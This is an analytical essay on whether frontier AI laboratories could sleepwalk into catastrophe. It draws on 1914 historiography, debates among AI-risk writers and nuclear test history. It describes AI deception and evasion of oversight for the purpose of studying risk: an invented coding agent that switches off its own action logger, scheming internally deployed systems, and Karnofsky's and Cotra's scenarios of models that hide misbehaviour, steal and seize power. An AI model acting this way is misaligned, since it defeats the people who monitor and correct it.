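# Can a Highly Capable AI Organisation Sleepwalk into Catastrophe?

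## What it would mean for a capable organisation to sleepwalk

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. People who study AI risk disagree about whether such a company could cause a catastrophe without meaning to. Some think an organisation able to build these models would also foresee a disaster and stop. Others think technical skill gives little protection against the failures of judgement and structure that have ruined other expert organisations. The two groups often misunderstand each other, partly because "sleepwalk" and "capable" can each mean several things.

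Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) lead the field in late 2026, but their order is not secure. Anthropic ranked first in June on the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). By September, the firm rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level with Anthropic's best public model, at about 40% of the cost per task.

Lawmakers have tended to define the frontier by computing power. *California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for AI companies, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. That threshold is already a poor guide, and a model's capabilities are a better one. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less computing than that,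 including some that advanced the frontier.

### Which decisions could be catastrophic

A catastrophic step is a decision to train, use internally or release an AI system that causes very large, irreversible harm. California law sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic risk", at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. But its definition is useful because it covers risks from a company's development, storage and use of a model as well as from its deployment, which the statute defines as making the model available to outsiders.

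Releasing a model is the easiest case to picture. A model that gives expert help with a biological weapon gives it to anyone who asks, and a developer that has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) cannot recall the copies.

An AI model can be dangerous before anyone outside the organisation uses it. A thief can copy its weights, and it may already be able to act on a computer network. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists theft, misuse by insiders and harmful actions by autonomous systems among the harms possible before public deployment.

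Internal use gets the least attention from outsiders, who mostly cannot see it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, because their own researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable they have. A company that automates this labour pulls further ahead of its competitors, and may then prefer to keep its best system to itself.

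Stix and colleagues worry most that a company might unknowingly hand this work to a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system could gain access and resources while helping to build its successors, or while standing in for the safety researchers who were supposed to catch it. It might also run with lighter safeguards than the version sold to customers, though Stix and colleagues found no public evidence either way.

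In April 2025 much of this was a forecast. By 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* stated that developers increasingly use AI systems to build their successors. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) picked out an unreleased system from the company's August disclosures, labelled only "Model 2". It scored 62.8% on a test of its ability to substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz notes that there may be harmless reasons for keeping such a model in-house. It could, for example, be specialised for internal tasks.

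Besides writing code, the work includes generating training data, evaluating models and doing safety research, all of which *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) counts among the "privileged tasks" that define an internally deployed model. A flawed model doing this work could affect the tests meant to reveal its flaws. Internal use also stopped being a side issue for the industry after OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

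### What Clark meant by sleepwalking

The Cambridge historian Christopher Clark popularised the metaphor with *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), his book on how Europe went to war in 1914. The book's closing passage, quoted in the Times Higher Education review, calls the protagonists "watchful but unseeing".

In an interview with Kemp and Meduna (2014), *Are We Sleepwalking Towards War?*, Clark said that the war was no accident and that Europe's leaders bore responsibility for it. Their decisions were rational, even intelligent, by their own lights. But they had little awareness of the larger consequences, and their decisions together led to an outcome that no single decision had brought about. Clark rejects the idea that the leaders blundered into war half-conscious. In McGill Reporter's *Four Burning Questions for Christopher Clark*, he said they "walked towards danger in watchful, calculated steps".

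Clark (2014), in *Sleepwalkers*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, partly explains how well-informed people could be so unaware. War broke out within 37 days of the assassination at Sarajevo, yet on the morning of the assassination most of Europe's best-informed statesmen, perhaps all of them, would have said that a continental war had become less likely over the previous year or so. Two wars in the Balkans had ended without drawing in the great powers, and in May 1914 Sir Arthur Nicolson, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, wrote that he had never seen such calm international waters. Clark borrows the historian Margaret MacMillan's explanation that getting through a crisis can dull people's sense of danger rather than sharpen it.

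Winkler (2014), in *And deliver us from the war guilt*, disputes this picture, arguing that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, saw the risk clearly. Bethmann had resisted calls for a preventive war until that summer. Then, under pressure from the generals, he gave Austria-Hungary a "blank cheque" of support against Serbia, consciously accepting that a world war might follow. Winkler calls someone who acts like this a gambler. Winkler's main evidence is that Bethmann told a member of parliament, a few months after leaving office, that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense", because the military had advised that Germany could still fight without defeat then but not in two years' time.

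The remark deserves some caution because it came after the event, from a man with every reason to shift blame onto the generals. But it is also a damaging admission. Winkler is not alone. Mombauer's survey of the centenary debate, *Guilt or Responsibility?* (2015), reports that Michael Epkenhans wants historians to drop the word "sleepwalkers" because the leaders "knew exactly what they were doing".

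Calling three different failures "sleepwalking" hides what went wrong in each. Nicolson's forecast misjudged the danger. Winkler seems right that Bethmann recognised the danger and went ahead anyway. In part of Clark's account, each power acts sensibly but the system still ends in catastrophe, which can happen even when everyone sees the danger.

### Four ways to take the same step

The cases differ in what the people in a laboratory knew and believed at the time, and in what they would have done if their rivals had behaved differently.

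1. *Unseen danger.* Nobody in the laboratory had a sign of the danger when it took the step.
2. *Discounted danger.* Somebody had a sign, but the laboratory went ahead on an estimate of the risk well below what the sign supported. A warning that never got past an engineer's desk belongs here too: the organisation had the information and gave it no weight.
3. *Knowing gamble.* The decision-makers recognised the danger and went ahead because the expected gain seemed worth it. They would have done so with no rival in sight.
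4. *Compelled step.* The decision-makers recognised the danger and would have held back if their rivals had held back too. They went ahead because they expected the rivals to do so anyway. Race dynamics, the incentives that lead competing developers to spend less on safety than they would if all could hold back, produce steps of this kind.

An organisation sleepwalks into a danger only if it fails to see the danger or discounts it. This usage is narrower than Clark's, which includes outcomes that could also result from a step the organisation was forced to take.

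An invented example shows how little of the difference is visible from outside. A laboratory wants to use its new coding agent for its own research, so it runs 2,000 tests. In three of them, the program that logs the agent's actions stops partway through. The engineers make a fix and run 500 new tests, and the logging program keeps running in all of them. The head of research approves internal use. Four months later, the agent does enormous and irreversible harm.

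Suppose the engineers had traced the three failures to the test software, which crashed the logger even with no AI running, and had correctly repaired it. Suppose the harm then came from a flaw that no test at the time could have revealed. The organisation would not have seen the danger, and the misbehaviour in the test would have had nothing to do with it.

Suppose instead that the agent had switched the logger off itself, and that the fix was a round of retraining. The researcher who found the problem warned that retraining might only have taught the agent to recognise a test. The people at the approval meeting heard that the problem was "resolved", and none of them worked out how strong the evidence from the clean retest was, though the calculation is short. If retraining had changed nothing, the agent would still disable the log in about 3 runs out of 2,000, or 0.15%. The chance of seeing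 no failures in 500 runs would then be (1 − 0.0015)^500, or about 47%. The laboratory had seen the danger but discounted it, because it took the clean retest as proof that retraining had worked when an unchanged agent had nearly an even chance of producing the same result.

Suppose instead that someone at the same meeting does the calculation. The leaders accept that the behaviour may persist and write down a 2% chance of disaster. They weigh this against new medicines and a great deal of revenue. Their nearest competitor is two years behind, so nothing forces them to proceed, but they approve anyway. They are gambling knowingly, though whether the gain was worth the risk was their own judgement, and most of the people who would bear the loss were not at the meeting.

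An example of a compelled step has the same 2% but closer competitors, with two rivals weeks away from using similar agents. The head of research calls both and offers to wait six months for a better test if they will do the same. One refuses, and the laboratory goes ahead. The call matters because it is easy to say afterwards that "they would have done it anyway". Without some evidence that the laboratory would have stopped, a compelled step is hard to tell from a gamble that uses this as an excuse.

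Real cases will be harder to classify. People who badly want to launch can persuade themselves that a 2% risk is only 0.1% and feel that they are not gambling, which puts them somewhere between a gamble and a discounted danger. Two executives in the same meeting may also be in different positions if one has read the researcher's warning and the other only the summary. The cases are still worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. Better tests would have helped with the unseen flaw, but not with leaders who had read the results and accepted the risk. An agreement among rivals would free a laboratory from a compelled step, but it would not correct a laboratory's mistaken belief that its agent is cured.

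Production pressure, which is pressure from schedules, budgets or rivals to deliver, matters in every version of the approval meeting. It makes safety work look like delay, because the time and money needed for another month of testing are obvious, while the accident the testing might prevent is not on any schedule.

The burden of proof falls either on those who want to proceed, who must show that the work is safe, or on those who object, who must show that it is unsafe. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that would place the burden on the builders. Each laboratory would commit not to cross agreed limits until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

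### Three meanings of "capable"

The leading laboratories are clearly good at building AI. Problems arise when people treat that skill as proof that the laboratories can also judge the dangers of what they build, and can make and carry out good decisions as organisations.

An organisation's skill at judging danger does not automatically keep up with its skill at building. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside study, made with unusually deep access, of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers, like METR's, were significantly uncertain about what to make of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot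 check the judgement for themselves. Two weeks later METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they grew. The researchers may well be the best judges available and still not judge well enough for the decision they face.

Deciding well as an organisation is a separate skill, and a laboratory full of people with excellent judgement could lack it. The events of 1914 illustrate this better than the image of sleepwalking suggests. Clark describes governments in which power kept shifting and foreign diplomats constantly had to report on who was actually running policy. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, favoured an understanding with France that most of the cabinet did not back. France's ambassador in London, Paul Cambon, told a colleague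 that he burned instructions from Paris that displeased him. These were able and experienced people, but a sound judgement by any one of them might not have become state policy.

Outsiders know little about how well frontier laboratories make decisions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found that external checks mostly concern narrow technical claims, with little evidence that they cover company-wide governance or whether a company follows its own safety rules. The laboratories may still make decisions very well, but a high score on a model benchmark is not evidence that they do.

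## The argument that a capable organisation would stop in time

Some researchers think the worry about sleepwalking is overdone, because anyone able to build a dangerous AI system would notice the danger and stop. No single author sets out the whole case. Pieced together from several of them, it has four premises:

1. Whoever can build a dangerous system can recognise the danger.
2. What an organisation's staff know, the organisation knows.
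3. An organisation that sees a catastrophe coming, and does not want it, will not cause it.
4. The organisation will have time to stop or correct course.

The conclusion depends on all four conditions. A laboratory that cannot recognise the danger has no reason to stop. If its engineers recognise the danger but its leaders never hear of it, the leaders will approve the step in good faith. Leaders who do hear may still go ahead, either because they knowingly accept the risk or because they expect a rival to do the same thing next month. And a laboratory with good judgement and good intentions may not learn what it has built until it can no longer switch it off.

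### How strong each premise is

None of the four is a believable guarantee, and the people who rely on them mostly do not claim otherwise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the best-known sceptics of AI catastrophe, yet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they list faults that skilled builders missed. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal validation, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors having already suspected sepsis. The developers of the early Bing chatbot evidently did not expect conversations to last more than a few turns, and in long ones it behaved erratically. People who can build a system also tend to recognise what is wrong with it, but these cases show that they sometimes do not.

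Hardly anyone defends the premise that organisations know what their staff know. Writers tend to assume it when they move from what researchers would notice to what a company would do. The summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), an interview with an AI safety researcher, goes from AI researchers correcting safety problems in one line to institutions being careful in the next, without explaining how the researchers' knowledge reaches whoever runs the institution.

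The third premise is nearly self-evident if "sees a catastrophe coming" means being certain of it. But laboratories have to act on probabilities. Leaders who accept a 2% chance of disaster also see a 98% chance that nothing goes wrong, and many decent people have taken risks they shouldn't have. So this premise too describes only a tendency, which is weaker when the estimated risk is smaller. Whether there will be time to stop depends on how fast AI improves, which no single laboratory controls.

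An argument gets weaker as it relies on more premises that are only usually true. Suppose each of the four premises holds in 95% of the cases where a laboratory is about to take a catastrophic step, given that the earlier ones held. The laboratory then stops in 0.95^4, or about 81%, of those cases and goes ahead in nearly one in five. To bring that down to one in a hundred, each premise would have to hold about 99.75% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, and they don't show how often such cases arise, which may be almost never. A regulator or an outside defence might also catch what the laboratory missed. Still, even if every premise is very likely, the conclusion can be too weak to rely on when the harm is irreversible.

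### Why developers might notice and stop

In the interview, Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. He said that 90% felt far too confident for a prediction of this kind, but that it still felt more like 90% than anything lower. The estimate does not cover other ways that AI could do enormous harm. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) lists Paul Christiano, Adam Gleave, Robin Hanson and Ernest Davis as other researchers who were relatively optimistic.

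Shah's main reason was that AI would improve gradually. Weaker systems would fail in small ways before stronger ones could fail in large ways, and people would learn from the small failures. He gave the example of fairness, which attracted a great deal of research after someone noticed that AI systems treated some groups of people unfairly. Companies kept using the systems meanwhile, and Shah thought this was right because the benefits outweighed the harm.

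An interviewer asked about a system that hides its faults. Shah agreed that almost any route to extinction would involve deception, because people would turn off a system that ignored their ability to interfere. But he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier, clumsier deception first. That part of his forecast has held up. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that leading models had shown some deceptive behaviour, and that testing for it was a standard part of safety evaluation.

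People still disagree about how researchers would respond once they caught a problem. Shah expected them to find the cause and fix it. He knew that others expected them to patch the symptom and redeploy, and said he was unsure why their intuitions differed from his. He said that historical studies of how people have handled new technologies, and studies of how AI researchers handle problems now, could change his mind. Naming this evidence is much more useful than giving the 90% figure, because it lets others investigate the disagreement instead of only comparing intuitions.

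Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about organisations that buy and use AI. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might take this literally and ignore traffic laws or try to steal, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. A system has to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, so a badly flawed one should fail early. They regard deception as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and point out that defenders can examine a model's internals.

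This argument is convincing for a hospital or a bank, but less so for a laboratory using its own newest model, because there is no cautious outside customer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. A coding agent that helps to build its successor doesn't fit neatly into either category, and it may have access to important systems before any outside buyer has tried it on something minor.

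#### Sharing the danger

Developers also have a personal reason to be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. Shah thought this made AI unlike nuclear deterrence, in which each side needs a credible threat to hurt the other. Even if the United States and China both believed that the first to build human-level AI "just wins the universe", he expected the prospect of extinction to make them significantly less reckless. He also doubted that the race had a finish line. If capabilities improve continuously, a slight lead brings only slightly more power, which is a poor reason to risk everyone's life.

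Sharing the danger gives a founder a real incentive to avoid catastrophe, but it is weaker than it looks because it only makes the founder count their own death. A founder who would accept a 2% chance of dying in return for an immense fortune imposes the same risk on billions of people who get little of the fortune. The incentive is much weaker for a catastrophe that kills thousands of strangers and leaves the laboratory's staff unharmed.

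At least one informed leader has not stopped, which also counts against the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone, note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe from AI at 10% to 25%. His estimate is for AI as a whole, so it does not mean he thinks any one Anthropic model carries that risk. But he still runs a company at the frontier despite that estimate and despite not wanting a catastrophe.

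#### Losing customers

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on commercial self-interest, and their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and deployed conservatively, and it has the best safety record of the four companies they compare. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla, also aggressive, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped to cause the companies' different outcomes, and the link is fairly direct for Cruise.

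But a regulator took that licence away, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that markets are enough by themselves. They say that races to the bottom on safety have been very common historically, citing garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines, and that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the cost of their accidents. They also give social media as a counterexample, because its harms are hard to trace to a product and competition has pushed companies towards heavier use of recommendation algorithms. A frontier laboratory could resemble either industry. A chatbot giving one customer dangerous advice is more like a car crash, while gradual harm spread over a whole society would be more like social media, and much harder to attribute to anyone.

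*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives reasons to doubt that these pressures carry over to AI. It lists market incentives, liability law and regulation as the usual reasons companies invest in safety, and argues that all three appear to be weaker in AI than in most industries. Competition could weaken them further by rewarding speed. When a company loses its customers after a crash, it and its rivals can learn from the failure, but no company can learn from a catastrophe that ends the market. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point for a company so large that its failure "might take down civilization with it", and they propose avoiding such a concentration of power.

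#### Distrusting the product

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that AI systems are at a disadvantage as workers because we do not understand their values well enough to predict what they will do. This makes them costly to use even when they are harmless. Where trust matters, companies may prefer people working with simpler tools. She also thinks companies would avoid the most single-minded AI if it kept producing expensive surprises, though she expects them to go further towards such systems than would be best for society, because others would bear some of the damage.

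Katja Grace's essay is about gaps in the case for AI catastrophe. She is sometimes grouped with people who think laboratories would stop, but she does not argue that they would. Her essay gives some support to the premise that there would be time to stop, since she knows of no strong reason to expect very fast progress around human level. She also argues that a case for AI catastrophe must be missing something if it applies equally to corporations, which are powerful and pursue their own goals but have not destroyed the world. But she ends by calling existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern". Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that her objections either already have answers or disappear if the case is stated slightly differently.

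Her point about trust depends on users being able to tell that a system is untrustworthy. If training improves a system's apparent reliability faster than its actual reliability, an untrustworthy system will no longer be at a disadvantage, but it will still be dangerous.

### How the defenders' views have changed

Shah later moved towards agnosticism. By 2023 he was working at DeepMind and, according to the summary of 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (2023), thought that nobody had a very compelling argument that AI would be dangerous by default or that it would be safe by default. This doesn't contradict his 2019 figure of 90%, since he could have a hunch without a compelling argument for it. But he was more confident in the 2019 interview than in the 2023 one, so the 90% may not be his settled view.

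Narayanan and Kapoor still expect the slow pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society, but they have become more explicit about when their framework would no longer apply. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The 2025 essay had treated that possibility as less likely than a gradual increase in automation. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) later listed the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the questions on which society needs evidence.

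Slow adoption protects the outside world more than it protects the laboratory. Hospitals and ministries may take decades to reorganise around AI, which gives everyone time to find faults in what they adopt, but a laboratory can automate its own research without waiting for them.

### Two stories in which capable developers fail

Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Cold Takes, 2023) tells a story that starts with customer-service chatbots giving out false information and saying offensive things. Their makers train them to behave, and the problems become much rarer. Some people conclude that the market has taken care of safety. Years later, AI systems do much of the world's research, and the incidents are worse. Some systems fake data to make their new algorithms look good. Others, told to make money, break into bank accounts. The companies again train against the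 bad behaviour, and the incidents again become rarer, but this time because the systems have learned not to get caught.

Karnofsky describes an argument between two colleagues, A and B. A points to a chart that shows incidents falling almost to zero. B replies, correctly, that the chart would look the same if the systems had become better at hiding their misbehaviour. If honest and deceptive systems each had a 95% chance of producing a clean record, a clean record would not change the odds that a system was honest. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed clean because he was unusually good at concealing his doping.

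B then asks that those who want to go ahead bear the burden of proof. A answers that a less cautious company would go ahead anyway. B suggests asking the government to regulate everyone, and A says that other countries would catch up. B asks for better security, then for a bit more money for safety research, and gets neither. Later, the tools for reading a model's internals improve and begin to show systems that seek power whenever they can get away with it, but people dispute the readings. By the time many of them want to halt development, AI systems are improving too quickly and have too much influence for anyone to stop them.

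Karnofsky therefore denies three of the four premises. He argues that the builders cannot reliably recognise the danger, that those who are warned carry on, and that there is no time left at the end. He mostly grants the fourth, that the organisation knows what its staff know. B tells A that the company's own specialists spent about a week studying a system that had stolen money, but could not explain why it had done so. A calls this unfortunate and returns to the chart.

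A is also hard to place among the four cases. A believes that training has fixed the problem, which fits the case of a discounted danger. But A's first worry is that rivals will get to market sooner, and A later argues that holding back would only let one of them go ahead. Those arguments would fit a compelled step, but people who feel trapped by a race usually look harder for a way out. A rejects the one proposal that might have restrained the rivals, and even the small safety measures that would have caused little delay.

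Karnofsky wrote the story to help readers visualise the problem, and he calls his case for concern far from watertight. The story describes a possible outcome and isn't evidence that it will happen. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he argues that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working on the problem hardly grows. The story is enough to refute the four premises if they are treated as guarantees, but someone who treats them as strong tendencies can accept that the story is possible and still think it unlikely.

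Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Karnofsky at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had published a more technical version the year before. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes a fictional company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex by rewarding it for behaviour that human judges approve of. Judges make mistakes, so Alex sometimes earns more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. A capable enough Alex works this out and behaves impeccably whenever the judges could catch it. Once many copies of Alex are deployed and human control has weakened, the same motives give it reason to seize power. If Magma catches an early attempt and punishes it, Alex learns to be more patient.

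Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not, but only under three assumptions. The first is that this way of training keeps working as models grow. The second, "racing forward", is that companies train the most powerful models they can without pausing before the models could defeat humanity. The third, "naive safety effort", is that companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra adopts the assumptions about racing and safety as a starting point for discussion, not because she believes them, so her report is not evidence that laboratories would race. It does give a reason to doubt that builders can recognise the danger, because Magma's ordinary safety work succeeds by every measure Magma has.

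By the end of the report, Cotra suspects that the racing assumption will prove accurate, because powerful models would bring enormous benefits, those who fell behind would lose a great deal, and faster research would leave less time for each decision. The evidence could also stay ambiguous. If researchers stop finding bad behaviour, optimists will say that the training worked, and pessimists will say that the models have learned to pass tests. Uncontroversial proof might arrive only months before a takeover attempt, or after it. Cotra mentions that many safety researchers hope laboratories will keep going until they reach a danger zone and then become careful. That plan requires knowing where the zone begins, and her central argument is that the tests would look fine both before and after a laboratory entered it.

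She has since applied the same worry to real companies. By October 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to use AI increasingly in their own safety work. In an interview recorded that month, whose transcript 80,000 Hours published, she said that people can check everything the AI does, which slows progress, or stop checking, which could "hand the AIs the power to take over". A summary of the interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, adds that none of the companies had committed to moving a particular share of its AI labour to safety when the time came. Without such a commitment, a company under pressure can move less than it meant to.

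### Whether reckless companies are too incompetent to matter

A careless laboratory might not stop even if a careful one would. One reassuring answer is that a company that is sloppy about safety will be sloppy about everything else, and so will never build anything powerful enough to be dangerous. Cruise and Uber fit this pattern fairly well.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument that a capable organisation would stop in time in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Corner-cutting is often competitive," they write. They cite Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose management played down known flaws in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies remain giants in highly competitive industries. Their AI example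 is Elon Musk's company xAI, which, according to a July 2025 headline, had landed a Defense Department contract while the most advanced version of its chatbot, Grok, was still identifying as Adolf Hitler.

These cases show that companies can survive a scandal, but not that cutting corners helped them. Volkswagen and Boeing were already huge, with enough money and customers to absorb losses that would have ruined a smaller company, and either might be stronger today had it behaved better. To show that cutting corners helped, one would need to compare what each company gained in time or sales with what it later lost in fines, recalls and orders, or to find similar companies that differed mainly in how careful they were. Yudkowsky and Soares do neither. They say only that it is "not obvious" that the companies are less competitive for it, which is a much weaker claim than their opening line.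 The xAI headline is even weaker evidence, since a contract awarded despite an embarrassment is little guide to what the embarrassing habits contributed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's car companies have the same problem in reverse. Four firms in one young industry are a small sample, and Tesla's outcome was still undecided in 2025. Both sets of examples also leave out the most useful cases, careful companies that failed because a faster rival beat them. These are hard to find because a company that spent its money on testing and then went bankrupt makes no headlines about safety.

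Yudkowsky and Soares do not need the stronger claim, though. Volkswagen built cars that millions of people wanted and software good enough to fool regulators for seven years, so recklessness does not reliably mean incompetence. Such companies may eventually suffer for their recklessness, but that offers little protection. Boeing's losses came after the crashes, and a laboratory would need to be competent only until it took a catastrophic step.

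## When the experts' own estimate of the danger is wrong

Two episodes from the early history of nuclear weapons are relevant to the premise that anyone who can build a dangerous system can recognise the danger. Both involved the physicists of the American bomb programme, who were among the best in the world and knew the stakes were high. They judged one danger correctly before they had built anything, but twelve years later they misjudged another, and radioactive fallout reached hundreds of people.

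### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might behave. *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) credits one of them, Edward Teller, with raising the fear that a bomb might set off a fusion reaction in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding nitrogen fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

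Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reproduces a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, another of the group, recalled what happened next. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. At Los Alamos, Teller then had a colleague, Emil Konopinski, study it in more detail.

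People usually cite the calculation in LA-602, a 1946 report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. A 2026 forum post, *Nuclear Physics of Alex Zhao's Comment*, goes through it step by step. LA-602 compares how fast fusing nitrogen would add energy to hot air with how fast the air would lose it, mainly as radiation from electrons. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. Where the physicists were unsure of a quantity, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion would fuse whenever they collided.

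Even on these assumptions, the losses were larger at every temperature. According to *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020), air at 11 billion kelvins would lose about a thousand times as much energy as it gained. A real bomb only briefly reaches tens of millions of kelvins. At still higher temperatures, the ratio of losses to gains fell to a minimum of 1.6, but a bomb would have had to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to such a temperature. By the forum post's estimate, the first atomic bomb, exploded in the Trinity test of July 1945, fell short of this by a factor of about 100 million.

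LA-602 ended less confidently. It could not rule out "some other less simple mode of burning", and it recommended more work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The forum post is right that the scientists looked into the danger of igniting the atmosphere and found good reasons to dismiss it. The post responds to Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, who warned about an AI arms race in 2026 by telling roughly the popular version of the story, in which the scientists thought they might burn the sky and pressed the button anyway. But LA-602 dates from a year after the test, so the evidence for what they knew in July 1945 is partly their later recollections, and Bethe may have become more confident over time. When he testified to a Senate committee soon after the war, Time quoted him as saying only that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". In reply to a 1975 article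 he called it "simply impossible", and he told Horgan he had been completely certain at Trinity.

The Berkeley group was also wrong about a closely related question. Bethe recalled that in 1942 they thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, very easily, but it turned out to be very difficult. They erred on the safe side by overestimating how easy fusion was, but the mistake shows how new the subject was to them.

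#### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number in the story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959. As Yiu recounts, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. Compton told her it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. The calculated chance was slightly lower than the limit, so the work continued.

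If this happened, it would be an admirable example of a safety limit. LA-602 compares energy gains with energy losses and contains no probability. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had never seen the calculations. Bethe was not at the interview and was plainly tired of the story, so his word does not settle what Compton said. But nobody seems to have produced a calculation that gives a probability of three in a million.

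Later writers report the number inconsistently. Horgan gives it as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call the story apocryphal and give three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure.

The atmospheric ignition case is good evidence for the premise even without Compton's number. A physicist thought of the danger three years before there was a bomb to test, and his colleagues took it seriously and got the right answer. It helped that they knew which reaction to fear and could put an upper limit on it.

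### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), but got 15, a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Other accounts give the prediction as 5 megatons, or as a range of 4 to 8, all well below the actual yield.

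The mistake concerned the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that about 40% of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6, and that the designers underestimated how much the fuel as a whole would contribute to the explosion. They had treated the rest of the lithium, mostly lithium-7, as nearly inert. In the explosion, neutrons turned lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically. Warrior Maven's *Those Who Witnessed Castle Bravo Looked Into Armageddon* calls this a "tritium bonus".

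Fallout reached several inhabited atolls within hours, and the authorities evacuated Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik. A government history, Kunkle and Ristvet's *CASTLE BRAVO Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (2013), puts the number of overexposed islanders at about 665. People on Rongelap had burning skin and eyes, vomiting and diarrhoea, and in the following weeks developed skin lesions and lost hair. American researchers treated them under Project 4.1, which the National Security Archive describes as both providing care and using the accident to study what fallout does to human bodies. The fallout also contaminated a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom died.

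*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) classifies Bravo as a failure of the model rather than of the theory. The designers understood the general physics, but their model of this explosion left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. In the terms used for the four cases, this was an unseen danger. It resembles the accidents that the sociologist John Downer attributes to engineers' reasonable but false beliefs.

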